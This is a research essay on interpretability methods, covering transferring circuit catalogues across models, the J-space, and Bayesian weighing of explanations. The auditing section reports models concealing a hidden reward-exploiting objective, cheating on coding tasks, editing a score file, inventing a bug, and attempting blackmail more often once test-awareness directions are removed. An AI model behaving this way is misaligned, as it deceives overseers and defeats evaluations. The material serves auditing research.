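Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that the J-space never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variation in activations. The researchers split the model's representation of a concept into the component inside the J-space, which held 6 to 7 per cent of the variation, and the rest. They then asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and name it. When they swapped the J-space component for that of another sport, the new sport was among the model's top five answers in 59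 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped the rest. When they removed the most active J-space contents, the model still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell to nearly zero.

A dictionary that rebuilds 87 per cent of a layer's activations could therefore miss something as important as the J-space. Current dictionaries don't necessarily miss it, since some of their features line up with it.

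The team took its template from neuroscience rather than from the catalogue. Global workspace theory holds that people are conscious of information once it enters a small shared workspace that many brain systems can read. People can usually report such information, so the team looked for representations that a model could report. They then tested whether these representations had other properties of a workspace, such as being used in reasoning, and were surprised to find that they did.

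This is close to the top-down search that Olah warned about in 2023. A researcher who starts with a plausible idea can easily find false support for it, because a network contains many computations that correlate with any reasonable hypothesis. In his example, a researcher looks for a dog-head detector in a layer that has only detectors for snouts, fur and eyes. Those are enough to predict a dog's head, so a classifier trained on that layer will seem to find the dog-head detector.

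Several experiments make that explanation less likely here. In the naming task, the small effect of the component outside the J-space disappeared when the researchers prevented that component from re-entering the J-space. They also found a small group of attention heads that copy J-space contents from one position to another. Removing these heads reduced how often the model reported a concept the researchers had inserted, from 54 to 9 per cent, while removing the same number of random heads from the same layers did not reduce it. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind reports, in his contribution to *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), that his team replicated the core claims in Qwen 3.6 27B.

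The comparison with the brain is less secure. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory, objected that the first version of the study had not shown the sudden, all-or-nothing entry into the workspace that researchers see in brains. The Anthropic team then added an experiment with ambiguous inputs, in which the J-space tended to settle on one interpretation. They still don't claim that language models have every feature the theory describes. For someone interpreting a new model, it matters more that a small part of the activations has a large effect on what the model can report and reason about.

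Researchers had already found parts of this structure. They had decoded the intermediate steps of two-step questions from middle layers and found small groups of heads that carry a representation of the current task. But nobody had connected these findings, and an inventory of known heads would not have shown how the parts fit together.

### Behaviour that small models don't have

Conjecture reports that Redwood Research calls work on models or behaviours that seem easy to interpret "streetlight interpretability". Easy cases are still worth studying because a small network trained on one task is likely to learn a cleaner algorithm, and biologists have learned a great deal by repeatedly studying a few species, such as fruit flies and mice. But the resulting catalogue describes what small models do with short, harmless prompts. GPT-2 and the Pythia models also lack the further training that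 turns a text predictor into an assistant.

Training a base model to be an assistant seems to change it in ways that matter for safety. The Anthropic team gave a base model and its assistant version a message from someone who had taken 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and was pleased that the pain had gone. As the assistant read the message, its top lens words included "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING". At the same point, the base model's included "pain", "now" and "feels". When the dose was a normal 1,000 milligrams, the assistant's words included "safe", while the base model's did not change.

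The team found a similar difference in role play. When the assistant was about to speak as another character, "disclaimer" and "fictional" often ranked high in the lens. On the same transcripts, neither word ever ranked high in the base model. A catalogue built from base models would have no entry for whatever makes these words rank high.

Arguably, this matters less than it seems, because training may mostly reuse what is already there. The J-space exists in the base model, before any assistant training. Other researchers cited by the Anthropic team found that a model represents the assistant with much the same machinery it uses for fictional characters, and uses the same directions for an emotion whether the user, a character or the assistant has it. Merullo and colleagues found that most of the main heads for the colour task in GPT-2 Medium also serve the Mary-and-John task. If new behaviour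 consists largely of old parts, a good catalogue of those parts could help explain much of what a model does, even if it does things GPT-2 couldn't.

A search can identify a model's parts without showing what the model is using them for. An attention head that copies an executive's name from an email would do the same thing in an honest summary and in a blackmail threat. Its catalogue entry would be correct in both cases but wouldn't help anyone tell them apart.

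### Searching without a template

Some methods don't need a list of known mechanisms. Sparse autoencoders, the most widely used, require only the assumption that activations are sums of a few directions. Someone still has to interpret each feature, usually from the texts that activate it most, and their expectations can again influence the result. A list of separate features can also hide a larger structure. Anthropic's dictionary contained the features that line up with the J-space, but nothing in the list indicated that they belong together.

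Another approach is to apply the same measurement to a model before and after training and look for the largest changes. The Anthropic team did this with Claude Haiku 4.5, which they had fine-tuned only on what it should write if someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect on its principles. In one test, they put the model in the position of an agent that had faked a software bug and asked it for a progress report. Although nobody asked the model to reflect, its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale where 0 is an open admission and 1 is a clear lie.

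The team ranked words by how much more active they had become in the lens. Many of the highest-ranked words concerned ethics or reflection, such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth". Removing the directions for 176 such words raised the score to 0.22 but left the original model's score at 0.25, so these directions seem to account for most of the improvement.

The ranking could include any word, but the researchers kept only those on their own list of ethics and reflection terms, so they didn't test any other changes. Comparing versions also requires access to a suitable earlier version and can't reveal a problem that both versions share.

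The ranking by Adler and colleagues needs only one model. For each head, they measured how much attention each type of token gives to every other type on average, across 2 million tokens of web text. From these averages, they predicted what the head should contribute given only which tokens are present, ignoring their order. A head's score is its average departure from this prediction:

$$\bar{S} = \operatorname{mean}_s\left[1 - \cos\left(\bar{z}_s,\; \hat{z}_s\right)\right]$$

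For each type of current token *s*, *z̄*<sub>s</sub> is the head's actual average output and *ẑ*<sub>s</sub> is the predicted one. Both leave out the part common to all token types. A score of 0 means the output points in exactly the predicted direction.

The ranking used no template, but it placed three induction heads 9th, 15th and 17th. It also placed five of the 11 name movers and backup name movers in the top 20, where chance would put one or two. In Pythia-160M, the scores had no clear relation to induction early in training, but the correlation rose to 0.71 at about the point where induction heads form. The method therefore picks out heads that depend on the particular text.

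The survey does not show what those heads do. The researchers could recognise the induction heads only because a test for them already existed, and they chose GPT-2 because so many of its heads have labels to check against. They had no comparable catalogue when they repeated the survey on Gemma-2-2B. In GPT-2, the three top-ranked heads carry information about position and had no earlier label. For another unfamiliar head, the researchers examined the eight cases where it departed most from the prediction, and in all eight its output pointed to the document's topic. They describe such labels as tentative.

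The ranking found the induction heads but placed the other half of the circuit, the previous-token heads that supply them, near the bottom. A previous-token head always attends one position back, so its average describes it well. The ranking would probably also overlook a head that behaves unusually only in response to a rare trigger, because the score averages over many texts.

| Search | What it starts from | What it can miss |
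|---|---|---|
| Feature dictionary | Directions that together rebuild a layer's activations | Representations that aren't directions; structures made of many features |
| Comparison before and after training | The same measurement on two versions of a model | Anything that both versions share |
| Ranking by deviation | Each head's own average behaviour | Heads that always do the same thing; rare behaviour |
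| Jacobian lens | Directions that make a model more likely to say a given token | Concepts without a one-token name; automatic behaviour |

### Auditing models with a known secret

Researchers can test what a search misses by hiding something in a model and seeing whether people find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit supposed biases in the systems that score its answers, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three teams had access to the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. Their methods included sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and prompts designed to make the model reveal itself. The fourth team could only send the model messages and did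 not find it.

These were open investigations rather than scans for documented circuits, so the result favours searching without templates. The training data contained strong clues, however, which makes the result weaker evidence about interpretability than it may seem. Giving a team the weights but not the data would have better tested what the model's internals reveal.

The Anthropic team later applied the Jacobian lens to the same model. At the start of the model's answers, "reward" and "bias" often appeared among the top 25 lens words, even when the question was to multiply 17 by 23. Neither word appeared in a comparison model without the hidden objective. The older logit lens showed neither word at the same positions in the model with the objective.

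However, the researchers already knew the objective when they counted two words that fit it. An auditor who didn't know it might have overlooked those words in a list with more ordinary ones such as "chat", "assistant" and "prompt".

The team also examined a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. They compared a normal version with the model at three stages of its training, using 40 ordinary coding requests and a fixed list of words about deception. Words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" were common in the lens at all three stages and almost absent in the normal version. At the first stage, however, the model had only trained on documents about cheating and had not yet practised it. The words may therefore reflect what a model was trained on as much as what it is disposed to do. On requests that didn't involve code, the lens showed nothing unusual at any stage.

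Awareness of being tested is harder to study because researchers don't plant it in the model. The Anthropic team used a scenario in which Claude Sonnet 4.5, working as an email assistant, learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down. The words "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens early in the prompt, before the model had written anything. The researchers then removed the directions for these and related words, such as "scenario" and "simulation".

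| | Unaltered model | After removing the directions |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the model says that the scenario is a test | 71% | 3% |
| Runs in which it attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 |

The model's good behaviour in the unaltered runs therefore seems to depend partly on recognising the test, although it still refused in most of the altered runs. Damage to the model might also make it behave worse, so removing an equal number of unrelated words would be a useful control. Even so, neither a scan for known heads nor the model's clean record alone would have given an evaluator reason to check for this dependence.

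Anthropic has also used the lens on transcripts from its pre-release safety audit of Claude Opus 4.6. In one, the model had to improve a system's performance score but instead edited the file that contained the score. "Manipulation" appeared in the lens as the model typed the false numbers. In another, the model failed to find a software bug and decided to invent one, and "panic" appeared at the point where it changed course. These readings help to explain what the model was doing, but the misconduct was already visible in the transcripts, so they are not examples of internal evidence revealing a problem that auditors would otherwise have missed.

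Nanda thinks the lens will be useful but limited. Auditors could use it, for example, to generate hypotheses about strange behaviour. The Anthropic team also rejects the claim that monitoring the J-space would be sufficient. When a model continues a Spanish text, it keeps writing in Spanish even after researchers replace "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space, because such a well-practised task doesn't depend on the J-space. If training reinforced a harmful behaviour often enough, that behaviour might become automatic in the same way and not show up in the lens.

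## When is it warranted to start from the catalogue, and how much weight should it get?

Two heads in different models can get the same score on the test for induction heads even though one is probably an induction head and the other probably isn't. Bayes' rule shows why. Researchers rarely know the values the rule needs, but made-up values are enough to show which inputs matter most.

### What a positive test is worth

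Let *H* be the hypothesis that a head is a true induction head, meaning one that works through the documented mechanism. Let *E* be the result that it passes the random-token test. Given that result, the probability of *H* is

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E \mid H)\,P(H) + P(E \mid \text{not } H)\,P(\text{not } H)}$$

*P*(*H*) is the prior, here the share of the model's heads that are true induction heads. *P*(*E* | *H*) is how often a true induction head passes the test, and *P*(*E* | not *H*) is how often other heads pass it.

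The table compares two invented models, each with 208 heads. True induction heads make up 5 per cent of the heads in one model and only 0.5 per cent in the other. In both models, 95 per cent of true induction heads pass a test for induction heads, as do 2 per cent of the other heads.

| | Base rate 5% | Base rate 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| True induction heads among the 208 | 10.4 | 1.04 |
| True induction heads that pass | 9.9 | 0.99 |
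| Other heads that pass | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| Probability that a head that passes is genuine | 71% | 19% |
| Probability after it also passes a causal test | 96% | 70% |

The test is equally accurate in both models, but the second has so few true induction heads that false positives outnumber them by about four to one.

The last row adds a causal test, such as swapping the records of two preceding tokens and checking whether the head's attention follows the swap. In the example, a true induction head is ten times more likely to pass this test than a head that passed the first test for some other reason. Passing therefore multiplies the odds that the head is a true induction head by ten. A probability of 71 per cent is odds of 2.5 to 1, which become 25 to 1, or 96 per cent. In the second model, the odds rise from about 0.24 to 2.4, or 70 per cent.

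The relevant base rate is the share of heads that are induction heads, not the share of transformers that have them. Nearly every transformer examined has induction heads, but *Through the Bottleneck* counted only 5 among 192 heads, or 2.6 per cent. At that base rate, a head that passed the first test in the example would have a 56 per cent chance of being an induction head.

The factor of ten also has to hold among heads that have already passed the first test. A head that uses pointer arithmetic, the second induction algorithm, attends to the right token and copies it, so it would pass the random-token test. Ablating it would hurt the model's ability to continue repeated text, just as ablating a true induction head would. The factor for these two mechanisms is therefore about 1, and the ablation doesn't change the odds between them.

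The test's error rates may not carry over to a new kind of model either. Millière and Buckner make a similar point about psychological tests, which are valid only if certain assumptions about the people taking them are true. They cite a 2023 study by Kosinski, in which GPT-3 did about as well as nine-year-olds on tasks that involve recognising someone else's false belief. Language models did much worse when Ullman made minor changes to the tasks. Olsson and colleagues could check their induction test against the weights only in small attention-only models. In a model with a different design, the 2 per cent in the example might be 10 per cent, and finding out would require checking some of the heads by other means.

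### Leaving room for something else

A researcher who works from a catalogue may compare only the explanations in it. In another invented example, a researcher considers two explanations for how a model completes an unusual surname: either induction heads copy it from earlier in the text (prior 0.75) or name movers do (prior 0.25). The researcher then gets an odd result, which would occur 10 per cent of the time if the first explanation were right and 2 per cent if the second were.

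The result was unlikely under both explanations. If their priors add up to 1, Bayes' rule can only divide the probability between them. The induction explanation ends at 94 per cent because the result was less unlikely under it. Suppose the researcher had instead reserved a prior of 0.2 for "something else", scaled the other two down in proportion, and judged that something else would produce the result 30 per cent of the time.

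| Explanation | Probability of the result | Prior, two explanations only | Final probability | Prior with room for something else | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | 0.1 | 0.75 | 94% | 0.6 | 48% |
| Name movers | 0.02 | 0.25 | 6% | 0.2 | 3% |
| Something else | 0.3 | 0 | 0% | 0.2 | 48% |

After the same experiment, a researcher who left no room for an unlisted explanation is nearly certain, while one who did leave room has good reason to keep looking.

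The weak point of this remedy is the figure of 0.3. If it were 0.01, the induction explanation would end at 91 per cent, and if it were 0.9, at 25 per cent. A researcher can work out how likely a result is under the induction explanation because that explanation makes predictions. "Something else" makes none of its own. The probability of a result under it is an average over every explanation that is not on the list:

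$$P(E \mid \text{something else}) = \sum_k P(E \mid U_k)\,P(U_k \mid \text{something else})$$

where each *U*<sub>k</sub> is an unlisted explanation. Nobody can calculate the sum without knowing what the explanations are.

Statisticians and philosophers call "something else" the catch-all hypothesis. *The "catch-all" factor* (2015) reprints remarks that the statistician Barnard made in a discussion published in 1962. He objected that the probabilities of a set of hypotheses add up to 1 only if the set includes every possible hypothesis, and he thought we can never list them all.

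One response is to leave the catch-all without a number, as the philosopher Abner Shimony suggested in 1970, and compare only the explanations on the list. In the surname example, the induction explanation ends up 15 times as probable as the name-mover explanation whether or not the researcher reserves any probability for the catch-all. The researcher can therefore defend that ratio, but not the claim that the induction explanation is 94 per cent probable. However, the ratio doesn't show whether either explanation is any good, which someone who wants to act on the result needs to know.

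Before a hypothesis is named, it is part of the catch-all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inductive Logic* give the example of a newly discovered disease, which was part of "some other cause" before it became a separate possible cause of a patient's symptoms. The philosopher John Earman worried in 1992 that if each new theory takes its probability from the catch-all, later theories have to start with less and less. For a catalogue of circuits, this would mean treating every new entry as a sign that few remain to be found. The discovery of the J-space in 2026, after six years of cataloguing, is a reason not to draw that conclusion.

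### Explanations nobody has thought of

How much to reserve depends on how often the right explanation is one that nobody had considered. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, the philosopher Kyle Stanford argues from the historical record that this happens regularly in science. When Aristotle's mechanics was dominant, the available evidence also supported the later theories of Descartes and Newton, but nobody had conceived of them. The same was true of each theory that followed. Stanford infers that today's best theories probably also have serious rivals that nobody has thought of yet.

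John Stuart Mill had already raised this worry in the nineteenth century. He wrote that a hypothesis might account for all the known facts while there were a thousand others, equally possible, that we cannot imagine because nothing in our experience resembles them. This is a particular danger with a catalogue, because researchers will most easily imagine the mechanisms it has made familiar.

Some philosophers think the mere possibility of a rival is no reason to doubt a good theory. Philip Kitcher replied by asking for an actual rival, whose seriousness we could then judge. Ruhmkorff argues that Stanford has not shown that scientists fail to think of some relevant alternatives, or that theories accepted today are likely to have plausible alternatives no one has thought of. Stanford himself accepts that history provides only fallible evidence.

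Interpretability has a short history, but parts of it fit Stanford's pattern. The researchers who proposed the matrix account of the permutation networks had not considered the coset account, which their evidence also supported. Olah and colleagues did not anticipate high-low frequency detectors either. These neurons confused them at first and seemed simple only in retrospect. They report that many neurons they studied didn't match their guesses about which features might exist.

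In Adler and colleagues' survey of GPT-2 small, only eight of the 20 top-ranked heads had a known role. This gives a very rough idea of how much probability to reserve for roles outside the catalogue. A reserve of 0.2 would have been too low for heads picked this way, by rank and without a template. It might be about right for a head that a researcher picked because it fits a catalogue entry, but nobody has measured that.

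Interpretability researchers have an advantage over physicists because they can often measure how much of an effect their explanation leaves out, even without a rival explanation in mind, as Scherlis did for induction heads. A large remainder is evidence for the catch-all, while a small one leaves it less to explain. This partly meets Kitcher's demand, since a researcher can have a specific reason for doubt before anyone has proposed a rival.

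### Which description should carry over?

A researcher who has the right explanation for one model can still describe that explanation in different ways, and only some of those descriptions will be true of other models.

Nelson Goodman showed that observations alone can't settle this choice. He defined an object as "grue" if it is green and first examined before a certain future date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue. But emeralds first examined after that date will be green if the first pattern continues and blue if the second does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014), the paradox shows that anyone who learns from experience needs to distinguish predicates that can be projected onto new cases from those that can't.

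The negative name movers in GPT-2 small are a real example. These heads could be described as lowering the score of the right answer or as lowering the score of whatever they attend to, and the Mary-and-John sentences gave no reason to prefer the first description. Only the second also held in GPT-2 Medium.

Goodman's own solution was to prefer words that people have often used in past projections, which he called entrenched. *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* argues that this doesn't solve the problem. It would also be a poor rule for catalogue entries, since a label can become entrenched simply because many researchers have read the same paper. A better sign is that people have used the description to predict something about a second model and then checked the prediction. "Induction head" has passed many such checks as a description of a head's behavior, but fewer as a description of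 its wiring.

A generalisation also needs a description of the models it covers. Researchers usually write about "language models", but most of the models they study learned mainly from English. Biderman and colleagues note that where developers have described their training data, it is often at least 90 per cent English. They also cite evidence that models trained in exactly the same way learn some languages more easily than others. The observations so far support a claim about models trained mostly on English just as well as a claim about all language models.

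### From rats to people

Biologists and economists also have to decide whether a mechanism found in one system exists in another, which is the subject of Daniel Steel's book *Across the Boundaries* (2008). Trott reviews the book in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* and suggests that many problems in research on language models are also problems of extrapolation.

The simplest policy, which Steel calls simple induction, is to assume that a causal relationship carries over to a new system unless there is a reason to think otherwise. Trott points out that this makes extrapolation easiest to justify when people know least about the new system, because they will be aware of few relevant differences. An interpretability researcher who follows this policy would trust the catalogue most in a model with an unfamiliar design that nobody has examined.

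Requiring evidence that the mechanism is the same in both systems creates a different problem, which Steel calls the extrapolator's circle. A researcher who has to trace the whole mechanism in the new system to justify the extrapolation no longer needs the original study, but if the researcher hasn't traced it, it is unclear what justifies the extrapolation.

Steel's answer is comparative process tracing, which compares the two systems only at the stages where an important difference is most likely. His main example is aflatoxin, a mould poison that causes liver cancer in rats but apparently not in mice. People exposed to it also had more liver cancer, but many of them had hepatitis B, another major cause. Researchers couldn't ethically test the poison on people, so they needed to know whether people are more like rats or mice.

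Researchers compared how mice, rats and people process aflatoxin. The first phase of metabolism was similar in all three. In the second phase, mice broke down the toxic product very effectively, but rats and people did not. In rats, the product attached to DNA in liver cells, which then had unusually many mutations of a particular kind. Human cells in the laboratory showed the same mutations. Researchers could therefore conclude that the rat was the better model without tracing the process from exposure to cancer in a living person.

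Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, explains the reasoning with a chain of causes:

$$C \rightarrow X \rightarrow A \rightarrow Z \rightarrow B \rightarrow E \rightarrow Y$$

*C* is exposure, *Y* is cancer, and *E* is a bottleneck, a late stage that any influence of *C* on *Y* has to pass through. If changing *C* still changes *E* in the new system, the earlier stages either work the same way or differ in ways that don't stop the effect. Checking *E* is then enough to conclude that *C* matters for *Y*. Khosrowi notes that another philosopher, Reiss, doubts whether the aflatoxin researchers escaped the circle.

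### What the circle means for neural networks

The circle is less of a problem here than in medicine if a researcher has the network's weights, because they can ablate any head, see what happens and restore it. Tracing a whole circuit in a new model may still take months, while a single patching experiment takes little time, so the catalogue is useful for suggesting which experiment to run. The circle remains a problem for outside researchers studying a commercial model whose weights are secret. They can only send it prompts, so any claim they make about its heads is an extrapolation from other models.

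Steel's method supports claims about a component's role better than claims about its mechanism. In the induction circuit, the late stage is the induction head's output. If that output responds normally to the repeated tokens and changes the prediction, the researcher can say that the head matters for the behaviour, which is the role claim. The bottleneck argument is meant to hold despite differences earlier in the chain, as long as the effect gets through, so it can't establish the mechanism claim. A pointer-arithmetic head would look the same at this stage, so the researcher also has to test the link to the previous-token head.

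A network may also have no bottleneck. In GPT-2 small, backup name mover heads take over when the main ones are removed, so no single head carries the whole effect. Steel's method also requires knowing where differences are likely. Biologists knew from other poisons that metabolism often varies between species. Interpretability researchers know of a few such differences between models, for example in how they store positions, but a mechanism nobody has thought of could differ at a stage nobody thought to check.

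Khosrowi distinguishes three levels at which two populations can differ. His examples come from public policy, but each level has a counterpart in neural networks.

| Level | Example from policy | Counterpart in a neural network |
|---|---|---|
| How common the relevant conditions are | Smaller classes help more where teachers are better, and some regions have better teachers | The same circuit matters more on text with many repeated phrases |
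| How strongly, and in which direction, a factor acts | Extra lessons help pupils in one place but lower their confidence in another, where classmates look down on those who need them | A head of the same type helps the right answer in one model and works against it in another |
| Which causes are connected at all | Free bed nets prevent malaria only if people hang them up, and some use them for fishing | The new model has no link between a previous-token head and the induction head |

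Economists have methods for adjusting for differences at the first level, but Khosrowi argues that these work only if the populations are alike at the other two. Testing a head on a wider range of text also addresses the first level, and it helps little if the wiring is different.

He also argues that explaining an effect that has already occurred is easier than predicting one that hasn't. In the aflatoxin case, people had been exposed and some had developed cancer, so there were data on both exposure and cancer. But if nobody in a region has ever had a bed net, observing the region can't show whether people would hang one up. Similarly, a researcher explaining why a model completed a surname can study the run in which it did so. Predicting what the model will do on untried inputs is harder, because the recorded activations contain no evidence of a mechanism that has never been active.

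For such cases, Khosrowi suggests finding evidence about parts of the mechanism, for instance by testing the insecticide on local mosquitoes before anyone hands out nets. Similarly, a researcher can activate one component of a network artificially and see what the rest does. This works for components the researcher already suspects, but it can't reveal an unknown trigger.

An intervention can also change the system it acts on. Trott describes one of Steel's examples, a Malaysian village where a new irrigation scheme made two rice harvests a year possible. Everyone benefited at first. Then landowners had to harvest quickly and hired machines, which lowered poorer villagers' wages and ended many of the customs that had tied the two groups together. An accurate account of the village before the scheme would not have predicted this. Ablating the name movers in GPT-2 small has a milder effect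 of the same kind, because it activates the backups. An explanation that is correct for the intact model can therefore give wrong predictions about an edited one.

### What should raise or lower the weight

A match should count for more when the new model resembles the models in which researchers tested the entry, in ways that affect the mechanism. Transformers of very different sizes may be alike in these ways, while two of the same size may differ because only one can use pointer arithmetic. Training data also matters. Biderman and colleagues cite experiments in which the variety of sentence structures in the data determined whether a model learned grammatical rules or superficial shortcuts. They also describe cases where a model was close to the point at which an ability emerges, and chance differences between training runs led to different internal mechanisms. Even models with closely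 matching designs and data may therefore work differently.

A known reason for a mechanism to recur deserves more weight than a long list of models that have it. Biderman and colleagues describe, for example, an orchid from Madagascar that Darwin examined in 1862. Its nectar lay almost 30 centimetres down, so he concluded that there must be a moth with a tongue long enough to reach it. Someone found the moth more than four decades later. Darwin based his prediction on what the orchid needed in order to reproduce, not on a count of orchids that have such moths.

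There is a similar reason to expect induction heads. Training text is full of repetition, copying from earlier text improves predictions, and an ordinary transformer needs at least two layers of heads to do it. Training experiments by Gonon and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues support this reasoning. It also helps predict exceptions, since a model that can copy by other means, or that saw little repetition in training, may have few induction heads or none. Nobody has given a comparable reason for expecting negative name movers, so finding them in one model is weaker evidence that the next will have them.

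The size of the unit matters partly because heads recur at higher measured rates than individual neurons, and partly because there are far more neurons to search. GPT-2 medium has 98,304 neurons. If exactly one is the counterpart of a documented neuron, and the test has the same error rates as in the example with 208 heads, about 1,966 other neurons will also pass. A neuron that passes then has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of being the right one. Searching for a particular neuron therefore requires a much stricter test than searching for a type of head.

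The last consideration is what a mistake would cost. Let *p* be the probability that an explanation is right, *L* the cost of acting on it if it is wrong, and *c* the cost of one more test. If the test would reveal a mistake, it is worth running as long as

$$(1 - p)\,L > c, \qquad \text{that is, as long as } p < 1 - \frac{c}{L}$$

The costs in the next table are invented, but they show how far the required probability depends on the decision.

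| Decision | Cost of a mistake, compared with one more test | Probability at which to stop testing |
|---|---|---|
| Which heads to examine first | Equal | Any |
| What to call a head in a diagram | 5 times | 80% |
| Whether to edit a head in a model that people use | 100 times | 99% |
| Whether a worrying behaviour is harmless | 1,000 times | 99.9% |

In the model where 5 per cent of heads are true induction heads, a head that has passed only the first test has a 71 per cent chance of being one, which is too low to label it an induction head. If it also passes the causal test, the chance rises to 96 per cent, which is high enough. Neither result would justify editing the head in a model that people use, or concluding that the behaviour is harmless.

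### A first scan and a final explanation

A first scan needs very little justification. Even in the model where only one head in 200 is a true induction head, the scan reduces 208 heads to about five, and the one true head is very probably among them. The scan is worth running if the test applies to parts of the new model and might save more hours than it takes. Each head that passes has a 19 per cent chance of being an induction head, which is too low to label it as one but high enough to make it well worth investigating. The researcher should therefore record these heads as candidates, and should decide before the scan to run a search without a template as well.

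Accepting a catalogued circuit as the final explanation takes far more evidence than using it as a starting hypothesis, mainly because the real cause may not be in the catalogue. Suppose a researcher begins with a 20 per cent probability that something unlisted is responsible and wants to lower it to 0.1 per cent before calling a behaviour harmless. The combined evidence must be about 250 times more likely under the listed explanation than under the unlisted ones. Three independent tests that each favoured the listed explanation by ten to one would be enough. In practice, tests designed around one template often miss the same alternatives, so the second and third may add little. Nobody can state the ratio with confidence either, because it depends on what the unlisted explanations would predict.

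Tests that don't rely on the template are therefore the most useful at this stage. If an idealised version of the proposed mechanism reproduces 99 per cent of a component's effect, on text that nobody chose to suit it, there is little left for an unlisted mechanism to explain. The template may have suggested where to look, but the evidence for the explanation then comes from measurements in the new model. Without those measurements, a researcher can claim only that the explanation is better than the others on the list.
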